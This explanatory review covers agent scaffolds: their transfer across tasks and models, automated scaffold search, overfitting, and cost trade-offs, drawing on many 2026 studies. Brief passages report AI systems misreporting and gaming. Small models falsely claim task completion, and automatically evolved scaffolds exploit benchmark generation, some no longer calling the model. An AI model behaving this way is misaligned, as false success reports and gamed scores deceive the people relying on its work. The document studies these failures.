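The general agent already had everything it needed to do what the specialised agent did. The environment description explains levels and attempts. It also includes instructions to reset the game after losing and avoid resetting otherwise, because every reset counts as an action. The prompt allows Codex to reorganise its records in any way.

Rodionov moved that last rule from the model to the control program. In this "scripted reset" version, the prompt forbids Codex to reset the game and asks it to report a loss, after which the control program resets the game. This adds no information, but it closed 34% to 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent.

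A rule in a text file helps only if the model retains it over hundreds of steps, identifies when it applies, and follows it every time. A program that checks for a lost game applies its rule every time. Record-keeping differs in a similar way. When the model loses level four for the third time, the specialised agent already has the first two attempts in labelled folders, while the general agent has them somewhere in a long numbered list of steps, and the model has to initiate a search for them.

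In some labyrinth runs, the agent first solved seven practice labyrinths with the map visible. With this practice, GPT-5.5's Baseline score at extra high effort fell from 63.3 to 58.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose slightly, from 60.4 to 62.6. The practice also left each model with a longer history to work from, which may have hurt the older GPT-5.5 more, though the experiment didn't test this.

A competing explanation is that the better scaffolds simply make the model think more. Each time Codex stops to report, it has to reason about what went wrong. In every row of the table, the agents that scored higher also used more tokens, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort the scripted reset tripled token use. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, the reset added 7 points for only 11% more tokens, which is harder to attribute to extra thinking. Higher token use can also result from success, because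 an agent that gets further has more levels to play. Rodionov leaves the question open. An experiment could separate the two explanations by interrupting the Baseline agent at random moments and asking it to reconsider, until it had used as many tokens as the version with the scripted reset. If its score rose as much, the extra thinking would explain the gain.

The scripted reset works only for ARC-AGI-3, because the program has to detect that a game is lost. The idea may apply more widely. Before starting any task, an agent could read the description, pick out the standing rules and write a small program to enforce them. If that worked, it would close part of the gap without a developer tailoring anything.

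### Specialising the model instead

A developer can also specialise a system by training the model on one kind of task. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects performance on other tasks. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld initially, so they first trained it on example runs. The first row of the table shows its success rates after that training.

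| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training in one environment raised the model's score there by 20 to 61 points and lowered its score in every other environment by 2 to 8 points. Some of these losses were large relative to the model's low starting scores. After training on household tasks, for example, it succeeded in SciWorld only slightly more than half as often as before.

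The losses were bigger in a second series of runs without the example-based training. In those runs, household training cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. But the model had only just learned to use WebShop, in 20 training steps that raised its success rate from almost zero. The household training mostly overwrote a new skill, so this result may overstate how much of an older skill would be lost.

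How much the model lost depended on how it had been trained. Training on abstract Sokoban puzzles did less damage than training on realistic household tasks, so a more realistic environment didn't mean a smaller loss. Liu and colleagues think that environments with more information to read and longer plans to make preserve general skills better, though four environments are a small sample. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training usually helped. These details raised a WebShop-trained model's score in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, which was higher than its score before training. Step-by-step reasoning mattered even more. Without it, the model trained on household tasks was still good at them, but its success rate in WebShop was only 1% instead of 30.5%.

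*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in agents trained to use tools. Performance fell to varying degrees when the requests, the tools or the tools' responses changed, whether the agents had been trained on examples or with reinforcement learning. As a remedy, Lv, Wu and colleagues propose adding disturbances to the training examples, similar to the irrelevant details that helped Liu and colleagues' models.

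Losses caused by a scaffold are easier to undo than losses caused by training. If a task-specific scaffold h lowers the score on another task u, the developer can go back to the plain scaffold h₀ and get S(m, h₀, u) again, because the model m hasn't changed. Training replaces m with a new model m′, whose score with the plain scaffold, S(m′, h₀, u), may be lower than m's, and changing the scaffold may not make up the difference.

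In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a developer can keep a copy of the original model and use the trained one only for the task it was trained on. Like a set of task-specific scaffolds, this requires a way to recognise each incoming task. The loss is unavoidable only when one model has to do everything. Companies that sell general models are in that position, but they train on many kinds of task at once, and an experiment that trains a small model on one environment at a time can't show how much they lose.

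*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes generalizable frameworks from generalizable agents. A framework is generalizable if it produces a good agent in any domain once it has training data from that domain, while an agent is generalizable if it does well in domains it wasn't trained for. Liu and colleagues' training method was a generalizable framework, since it worked in all four environments, but none of the four models it produced was a generalizable agent. A general scaffold can have the same limitation if the model inside it has been trained narrowly.

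## Whether a scaffold built for one model works with another

The tests on secret games and office work used a scaffold on new tasks. Developers also need to know how well a scaffold works when the model changes, since companies release new models every few months. Suppose a developer builds scaffold h for model m on task t. Transfer between tasks is the gain S(m, h, u) − S(m, h₀, u) on a new task u. Transfer between models is the gain S(m′, h, t) − S(m′, h₀, t) with a new model m′.

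A scaffold can transfer between models without transferring between tasks, and vice versa. If it contained the answers to every question in t, it would work equally well with any model but be useless on u. If it only corrected one model's tendency to leave files unsaved, it might help that model on many tasks but do nothing for a model without that tendency.

### Scaffold rankings for different models

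Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, describes a study of ten coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. When only the scaffold changed, GLM-5.2's score ranged from 23.2% to 52.4%, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B's from 15.2% to 36.0%. The rank correlation between the scaffold rankings for different models was −0.05, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Knowing the best scaffold for one model was therefore almost no help in predicting the best for another.

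The article is a second-hand account of the experiment, and ten scaffolds are few for estimating a correlation. If we treat them as a random sample of coding scaffolds, a result of −0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.6. Rankings can also change by chance when scaffolds are closely matched. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 150 data-analysis tasks twice in each of three scaffolds, and Claude Code came first in the first round and last in the second. Chance is less likely to explain the ten-scaffold result, given ranges of 21 and 29 points, unless a few very bad scaffolds account for most of those ranges.

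*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) provides stronger statistical evidence. It ran three small models in four scaffolds and tested whether the scaffolds helped every model equally. If they had, the test statistic would be below about 12.6 in 95% of experiments, but it was 229. On the same set of bugs, Qwen beat Nemotron 101 to 79 in SWE-agent, while Nemotron beat Qwen in another scaffold.

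Some scaffolds work well with several models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds, and Hermes Agent had the highest average score with all three models tested. But the gaps between scaffolds depended on the model. Nanobot trailed the best scaffold by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Running one model in another's scaffold

A low correlation between rankings doesn't show that a borrowed scaffold is useless, because every scaffold could help every model by a different amount. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) measured the gains directly. It used an automated method to build scaffolds for individual models on a software security benchmark, then swapped some of them:

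| Model | Scaffold built for | Change from base scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | +32.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +24.5 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-31B | −3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 |

The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer gave Gemma about three quarters of the gain it got from its own scaffold, but lowered GPT-OSS's score. The paper attributes this difference to the scaffold's general repair procedures, which Gemma lacked. A model that already has good procedures may gain nothing from them and be distracted by the extra instructions. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that researchers should always disclose the scaffold, give the similar example of a scaffold that makes a model check its own work, which helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

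*VERSE* (2026) found that ten scaffolds developed by automated methods with a small model gave an average gain close to zero when run unchanged with a different model. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as putting quotation marks in the wrong place in a shell command, still helped, but fixes for the original model's quirks did not.

That distinction may also explain a contrast in the HAL data. Gundlach and colleagues found that a self-debugging scaffold for scientific programming made every model more accurate and cheaper to run, while a web-research scaffold helped some models on GAIA and hurt others. Any model can use the error messages from its own programs, because it can't get that information without running them, but advice on how to search helps a model less if it already searches well.

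### Automated scaffold design

If each model needs its own scaffold, writing one by hand for every release would be expensive. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used a model to program new agents based on its earlier discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied a similar idea to a coding agent that edits its own code.

In the basic algorithm, a program runs a fixed model in a starting scaffold on a set of sample tasks, called the search set, and records the score. Another model, the proposer, reads the scaffold's code and the results and writes a changed version. The program runs the fixed model in the new version on the same tasks, keeps that version if it scores better, and repeats. Some systems also keep the failed versions so that the proposer can learn from them.

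*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold version in files. Its proposer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches the files for causes of failure. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. Access to the logs made a large difference on a text-classification task. The best scaffold reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read the logs, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries of the runs.

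Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, instead require the proposer to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break. The program tests these predictions in the next round and reverses edits that don't work. About 34% of the predicted fixes happened, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. The proposer was much worse at predicting damage, anticipating only 11% of the tasks its edits broke. A search can therefore add plausible improvements while unexpectedly making the scaffold worse at other tasks.

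### Gains on new tasks and new models

The two teams tested transfer in different ways. The table gives gains in points over ACE (a hand-designed method that builds up written notes) for text classification, over no retrieval for mathematics, and over a shell-only scaffold for the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.

| Search | Same benchmark | New tasks, same model | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
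| Meta-Harness, text classification | +7.7 | +2.9 | |
| Meta-Harness, mathematics | | +3.0 | about +5.1 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, command line | +7.3 | +0.4 | +5.1 to +10.1 |

Lee and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to search for a text classification scaffold on three datasets. The resulting scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out questions from those datasets, against 40.9% for ACE. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE. The scaffold still helped on the new datasets, but its advantage fell from 7.7 points to 2.9, though ACE's higher score there also left less room for improvement.

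The mathematics result is the best evidence of transfer between models, because the test also used new problems. Lee and colleagues ran an automated search on 250 olympiad problems for a way to retrieve useful solved examples, and chose the final version using GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested it on 200 new problems. Four models not used in the search gained about 5.1 points on average, compared with 3.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. The average gain across all five models was 4.7 points, but most of it came from having any retrieval at all. A standard keyword search gained 3.4 points, so the automated search added only 1.3.

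Lin and colleagues searched for a better scaffold using all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. They then ran the finished scaffold on the same tasks with DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models, which gained 10.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at two other effort levels. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the step and time limits, which the search had tuned for high effort. Choosing the best of ten measured scores may also have inflated the original 7.3-point gain.

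These results cover four model families, including GPT, and show that the scaffold works with more than one model. But the tasks were the same ones used in the search. When Lin and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 and switched to the 500 bug repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, though the scaffold also cut token use by 12%.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a scaffold with GPT-5.4 and then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet gained 8.0 points on the tasks used to evolve the scaffold and 3.4 on the others. Judging from the percentages, only about a tenth of the tasks were used to evolve it, so a few lucky results could account for much of the difference between the two gains.

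How well a scaffold transfers may also depend on the method used to optimise it. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested the weaker Haiku 4.5 on a set of assistant tasks, using scaffolds that several methods had optimised with Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 30.2% with Meta-Harness's and 35.6% with AutoSaddler's.

### Overfitting by repeated selection

Searching through versions of a scaffold can raise the best score without improving the scaffold. Suppose every version would average 70% over many runs, but measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten versions will then score about 74.6% on average, and the best of 60 about 77%. Rerunning the winner would show that luck had raised its score, because the new score would probably fall back towards 70%.

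A rerun can't expose edits that work only on the sample tasks. If three sample tasks need the same obscure program, a search may add instructions for that program and keep them because the score rises. The gain is repeatable but disappears on tasks that don't use the program. To detect such edits, researchers set aside other tasks that the proposer never sees and run the finished scaffold on them once. If they use those tasks repeatedly to choose between versions, the tasks become part of the search.

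*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made this argument early on and added that the held-out test should match the generality developers claim. A bug-repair agent can be tested on new bugs, but an agent claimed to be general should be tested on new kinds of tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) keeps the held-out data outside the proposer's sandbox, so keeping it secret doesn't depend on the proposer following instructions. *TransHarness* (2026) freezes each scaffold before testing it on other benchmarks.

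Neither Lee and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues set aside any Terminal-Bench 2 tasks for testing. Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark's 89 tasks are too few to split, and they checked their scaffold's code for text copied from specific tasks. Their scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. That is a lead of one or two tasks, measured on the same benchmark used to search for the scaffold.

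Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also fail to reveal overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined Meta-Harness in 16 settings and found that choosing the final version on a separate validation set helped in some of them but didn't reliably prevent overfitting. On ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks, gains on held-out tasks were almost as large as on the search set, yet the paper attributes 89% of the gain to overfitting. Some scaffolds contained fixed recipes that exploited how the benchmark generates its tasks, and the most extreme no longer called the model, so switching models would not affect performance.

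The ALFWorld scaffolds are evidence against Lee and colleagues' expectation that searches over code would be less prone to overfitting because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of hard-coded answers. But they also point out that overfitting in code is easy to see, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* gives an example. Its selected scaffold used one prompt if the average answer label was longer than 40 characters, another if there were at least 30 shorter labels, and a third otherwise. These rules suited the datasets used in the search, but on three new datasets, with 64 tries per question, the scaffold found a correct answer less often than the plain version did, by 6 to 11 points.

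### Does structure transfer better than wording?

Lin and colleagues added each part of their finished scaffold separately to the plain one:

| Part added | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Memory: 12 written lessons | +5.6 |
| Tools: a shell that shows hints from nearby files | +3.3 |
| Middleware: a forced check before finishing | +2.2 |
| System prompt: 79 lines of general rules | −2.3 |
| All four | +7.3 |

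Middleware here means code that runs between the model's steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that "factual harness structure transfers across tasks and models", while strategy written as prose does not. They ran this experiment with the original model on the original tasks, so it can't support that conclusion. The system prompt's loss is also about two tasks out of 89. And memory, the most useful part, consists of written lessons, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target.

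Their test on SWE-bench Verified is more relevant. Two rival methods that changed only the text given to the model scored 74.6% and 74.2%, slightly below the plain scaffold's 75.2%, but all four scores lie within 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Token use differed more clearly. The text-based methods used 11% to 29% more tokens than the plain scaffold, partly because the model had to reread the added text at every step.

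The *VERSE* results suggest that a component's content matters more than whether it is code or text. A fix for a common error can transfer in either form, and the ALFWorld recipes show that code can be extremely narrow. But code has the advantage of applying a rule every time, as the scripted reset did in Rodionov's experiment.

Researchers could test this directly by writing several general lessons and several benchmark-specific ones, each as both an instruction and code, and running every version with new models on new tasks. If structure itself transfers better than instructions, the code versions should keep more of their gains for both kinds of lesson.

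### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A company can also adapt a model and its scaffold to each other, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest Anthropic could do with Claude and Claude Code. During reinforcement learning, the model practises with particular tools, output formats and ways of shortening the history, and is rewarded for whatever works with them. Barbaste and colleagues cite the example of Lingma SWE-GPT, which its developers trained jointly with a software-repair process. Joint design could produce a better system whose model does worse outside it.

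*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) provides experimental evidence that further training can tie a model to its scaffold. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, training shifted a model's preferences towards the best actions in its training scaffold and made those preferences specific to that scaffold. Changing only how the scaffold presented the task could make the trained model fail most tasks, even though the right decision at each step stayed the same.

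The paper explains the effect by splitting a score into two parts:

score = C(h) − M(m, h)

C(h) is the ceiling, the best score possible in scaffold h. M(m, h) is the mismatch, the amount lost because model m doesn't choose the best actions in that scaffold. Training in a fixed scaffold can reduce only the mismatch, while changing the scaffold can affect both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old scaffold has a ceiling of 90 and a mismatch of 10, for a score of 80. A new scaffold raises the ceiling to 91 but also raises the mismatch to 20, so the score falls to 71. If further training then cuts the mismatch to 5, the score rises to 86. The new scaffold scores higher than the old one once its mismatch falls below 11, which is the old mismatch plus the rise in the ceiling. The experimenters saw a similar pattern when they let the model send several clicks at once. The score fell at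 first, but after adaptation it was higher than with continued training in the old scaffold. Testing a new scaffold with an unadapted model can therefore lead a company to reject a design that would have worked better after training.

Small web tasks can't show how closely scaffolds are tied to particular models in commercial products. Comparisons of companies' own scaffolds with outside ones give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests how well models find software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its maker's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0%.

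Other tests found no consistent advantage for native scaffolds. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.6% in Codex and Claude Opus 5's 69.8% in Claude Code. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li et al.) found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but that Codex was never the best for GPT. METR found no clear benefit from native scaffolds, and Ramp's results differed between models.

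Even if models consistently scored higher in their own companies' scaffolds, that wouldn't prove that joint training was the cause, because a company's scaffold might be better for every model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score on 36 AI research tasks was 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code. But its score was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which works with any company's models, than in Claude Code. Most of Kimi's gain therefore didn't require its maker's scaffold.

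A fuller test would run two companies' models, A and B, in both companies' scaffolds, a and b, and calculate the interaction:

[S(A, a) − S(A, b)] − [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

If scaffold a is simply better, both differences will be about equal and the result will be near zero. A large positive result would mean each model is better matched to its own company's scaffold. It wouldn't show whether the company had trained the model to suit the scaffold or designed the scaffold to suit the model. To find out, a company would have to train two copies of one model in different scaffolds and test each copy in both.

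## When a scaffold is cheaper than a stronger model

A developer who needs better results can spend money on a scaffold or on a stronger model. A scaffold takes work to adapt to each new model and often adds to running costs. Which option is cheaper depends on the price of each attempt, how often attempts succeed, and how many tasks the cost of building the scaffold is spread across.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

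Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared scaffolds and other techniques by converting their benefits into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a certain score on a benchmark, and a higher score with the technique. Let C′ be the training compute that a plain model would need to reach the higher score. Then

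compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a smaller model using a technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on how much extra training compute would match the technique's benefit. One case is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write code, test it, reflect on failures and search through alternatives. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 using LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took 10 times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was more than 10-fold. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem, which is worthwhile for a few hundred problems but probably not for a product with millions of users.

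Most of the reviewed techniques had gains of more than 5 times, and some had gains of more than 20 times. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives the typical gain as 5 to 20 times in its subtitle and 5 to 30 times in its text. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and newer models have some of the techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, built in.

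Gains from different benchmarks can't simply be multiplied. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on arithmetic and factual questions, a gain of more than a factor of 20. It gained nothing on translation. Multiplying its 20 by the 10 from LATS gives 200, but that isn't the gain on any benchmark, because Toolformer's 20 comes from arithmetic and factual questions and LATS's 10 comes from programming.

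Two techniques may fix the same errors, even on a single benchmark, so the second technique's gain has to be measured with the first already in place. Davidson and colleagues give one example of how much that second gain can vary. Training on carefully cleaned data had a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. Adding a majority vote over several answers raised the estimates to "more than 6" and "more than 2,000". The vote hardly changed the science estimate but multiplied the mathematics estimate by about 30, though these ratios are rough because they rely on lower bounds.

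The measure also fails when a bare model can't do the task at all, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Most work with agents now involves such tasks. Companies also seldom publish the training compute of their current models, so C′ would be largely a guess. Recent scaffold studies mostly report points, tokens and dollars instead, which are more useful to the people paying for the system.

### The break-even point

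Let c be the average cost of an attempt, including the cost of checking it, and s the chance that it succeeds. A developer who retries until an attempt passes will need 1/s attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. If building and maintaining the scaffold costs F in total, and it produces N accepted results over its lifetime, then

cost per accepted result = c/s + F/N

Now compare a cheap model in a scaffold (c₁, s₁) with a strong model without it (c₂, s₂). The scaffold pays for itself when

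N > F / (c₂/s₂ − c₁/s₁)

If the cheap model in its scaffold costs at least as much per accepted result as the strong model, no number of tasks will recover the cost of building the scaffold. The formula assumes that the developer can recognise a failure and that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt, but a wrong answer that reaches a customer may cost far more than either model.

### Jain's experiment

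In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had coding agents build the same product-search service ten times under each condition. The scaffold added machine-readable specifications, worked examples, and tools that tested the service during the build. Jain accepted a service only if it passed all 178 acceptance tests, which the agents never saw.

GPT-6 Sol passed on all ten attempts without the scaffold, at about $0.41 per attempt. With the scaffold it also passed on all ten, but it used 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 per attempt. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed on only three of ten attempts without the scaffold. With it, Luna passed on all ten, at $0.273 per attempt. In this test, Luna with the scaffold was therefore as reliable as Sol without it and cost a third less.

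According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, Luna's rejected services all passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. A typical fault was an extra header on outgoing messages. Luna could already do nearly all of the work, and the scaffold's tests could detect the remaining faults, so conditions were good for a scaffold to substitute for a stronger model.

The scaffold saves about 13 cents per service in model tokens, not counting the engineer's time. If writing the specifications and tests cost $2,000 (an invented figure), the scaffold would break even after about 15,000 services. No team needs the same product-search service that many times, so the economic case depends on how much of the scaffold a team can reuse for other services and whether it would have written the specifications anyway. Jain has a commercial interest in the answer, having founded Specmatic,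 a company that makes tools for testing software against such specifications.

The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's prices. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Luna's price per token is a twentieth of Sol's, but scaffolded Luna cost only a third less per service, so it must have used roughly 13 times as many tokens as bare Sol, weighted by price. When success rates are equal, a cheap model in a scaffold costs less than a stronger model only if the scaffold multiplies token use by less than the ratio of their prices. If Luna's price had been a tenth of Sol's, scaffolded Luna would have cost about $0.55 per service, more than bare Sol.

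Retrying bare Luna might have been even cheaper. At a 30% success rate, retrying would cost less per accepted service than the scaffold did if each attempt cost under 8.2 cents. If bare Luna used as many tokens as bare Sol, an attempt would cost about 2 cents and an accepted service about 7 cents. Retrying works only if the acceptance tests reject every faulty service and failures don't keep recurring for the same reason.

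Ten passes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. At that rate, Luna in the scaffold would cost $0.39 per accepted service, and its cost advantage over Sol would almost disappear if Sol never failed.

### When the stronger model costs less

A model with a higher price per token can be cheaper per correct result. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu asked agents to implement the compression format Zstd from its published specification. The last column below divides cost by success rate.

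| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per attempt | Fully correct | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $3.50 | 63% | $5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | $5.50 | 77% | $7.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | $1.00 | over 99% | about $1.01 |

Even if a scaffold added no cost and made GPT-5.6 Sol succeed every time, each attempt would still cost $3.50. To compete with Astra, the scaffold would have to cut that by more than two thirds. When Luu told GPT-5.6 Sol to test its work in particular ways, the results mostly got worse.

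*GVS5H* (2026) found the opposite with a scaffold in which a model acts as manager, planning the work and running up to ten rounds of it. The scaffold roughly tripled the cost on average, but GPT-5.6 Luna with the manager matched the accuracy of a single call to GPT-5.6 Terra at less than half the price. The single call is a weak baseline, though, and Terra might have done better in a minimal loop. The experiment also shows that list prices can mislead, because Qwen3.8-27B wrote more than 20 times as many tokens as either OpenAI model in a single pass through the problems.

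The formula counts every result as right or wrong, but some work earns partial credit. On the microscope-image tasks in *BIABench* (2026), a configuration with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80% of the best score for 2% of the cost. That is a good deal if a biologist can quickly spot and repair the flaws, but much less so if every analysis needs redoing.

### Similar accuracy at very different prices

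With the same model, two scaffolds can solve about the same number of tasks at very different costs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had typical failures that were the same with both models, such as OpenCode idling until time ran out.

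Other tests found smaller but still substantial differences in cost. *HarnessTax* (2026), a study from UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, ran seven coding models in three scaffolds and found almost no change in success but up to a fivefold difference in cost. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports from the same study that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code. None of the 42 comparisons between scaffolds showed a statistically significant difference in quality. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University experiment in which the cost per task varied up to threefold. Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found the same pattern outside coding, in investment-banking work.

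A scaffold that uses more tokens doesn't always cost more. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 used more tokens in Codex than in Smolagents but cost less, because more of them were input tokens, which are cheaper. Caching also lowers costs, since providers usually charge much less for text they have recently processed, such as the history that an agent loop resends. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, Kimi K3 had a cache rate of 88% for successful tasks in Codex and 68% in Claude Code. The median successful task cost $0.12 in Codex and $0.29 in Claude Code.

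Much of the money spent on running a scaffold can go to failed runs. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen Code, a coding scaffold for Alibaba's Qwen models. Solved tasks took about 259,000 tokens on average and unsolved ones 698,000. With a success rate of 30.5%, the scaffold used about 1.85 million tokens per solved task, 86% of them in failed runs. If it could have stopped each failed run after 259,000 tokens, it would have used less than half as many tokens per solved task. A scaffold can also keep running after it has solved the task. In Arjmandi's coding tests, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a working patch.

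Cost comparisons can be unreliable when usage records are missing. Arjmandi estimated that Claude Opus 4.8's cost per solved task was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in the neutral scaffold as in Anthropic's. But 58 runs left no usage record, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to.

Specialised scaffolds may also cost more. In the HAL results, Kapoor and Stroebl found that generalist scaffolds cost less than task-specific ones in 20 of 24 comparisons with the same model, although they were substantially less accurate. But a better scaffold can also lower the cost, as the Provider Adapter did on ARC-AGI-3.

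### How small a model can a scaffold support?

A model that runs on a laptop costs almost nothing per token, so if a scaffold could make it reliable, few alternatives would be cheaper. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters. Such models often stop before writing the required files, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird runs checks on the working folder and rejects a claim of completion if the checks fail.

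Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three open-source scaffolds, using four models with 2 to 35 billion parameters on 18 tasks. Mingbird averaged 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. The smallest model scored 0.821 with Mingbird and at most 0.271 with the other scaffolds. That 0.821 was higher than any other scaffold's average over all four models, which suggests that Mingbird made up for a considerable difference in model size.

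The rival scaffolds were a weak comparison, though. Their developers designed them for large cloud models and Unix-like systems, while this test used small models on Windows. One of them made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs. With the smallest model, 53 of the rivals' 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least 90 minutes.

A better estimate of Mingbird's value comes from a test on 18 tasks not used in the design. Switching off five of Mingbird's six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text didn't close the gap. Similarly, a written rule was less effective than a scripted reset in Rodionov's experiment.

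The checks can enforce procedure, such as confirming that a file exists before stopping, but they can't supply an analysis that the model doesn't know how to do. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows what may remain after a scaffold has fixed the procedural faults. An automated search spent 13 rounds revising a scaffold for Qwen3.5-4B. By the eighth round, failures caused by loops had fallen from 64% to 35%. The score on the 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.305 after eleven rounds, but was 0.269 when the researchers enlarged the context window. The model was still missing about 70% of the available score, on the same tasks the search had used. From that point, as the title suggests, training the model may be a better use of money than changing the scaffold further.

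### Upkeep and regressions

A scaffold still costs money after release. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that about 30% of the development effort on five open-source coding scaffolds went into fixing bugs. To see what the development work achieved, they tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug repairs, twice each, using the same model throughout.

The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Token use per task rose by roughly 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each run grew by 8%, and runs became 18% longer. These increases compounded because the scaffold resends everything at each step.

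Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, but part of that range is due to chance. The two runs of each release gave different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks. With that much randomness, 35 equally good releases would still spread over about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed. The updates may still have been useful in ways the flat trend doesn't show. Some added features such as new output formats and support for other languages, which matter to users but can't help with bug repair. Later releases may also have suited newer Qwen models better than the one tested.

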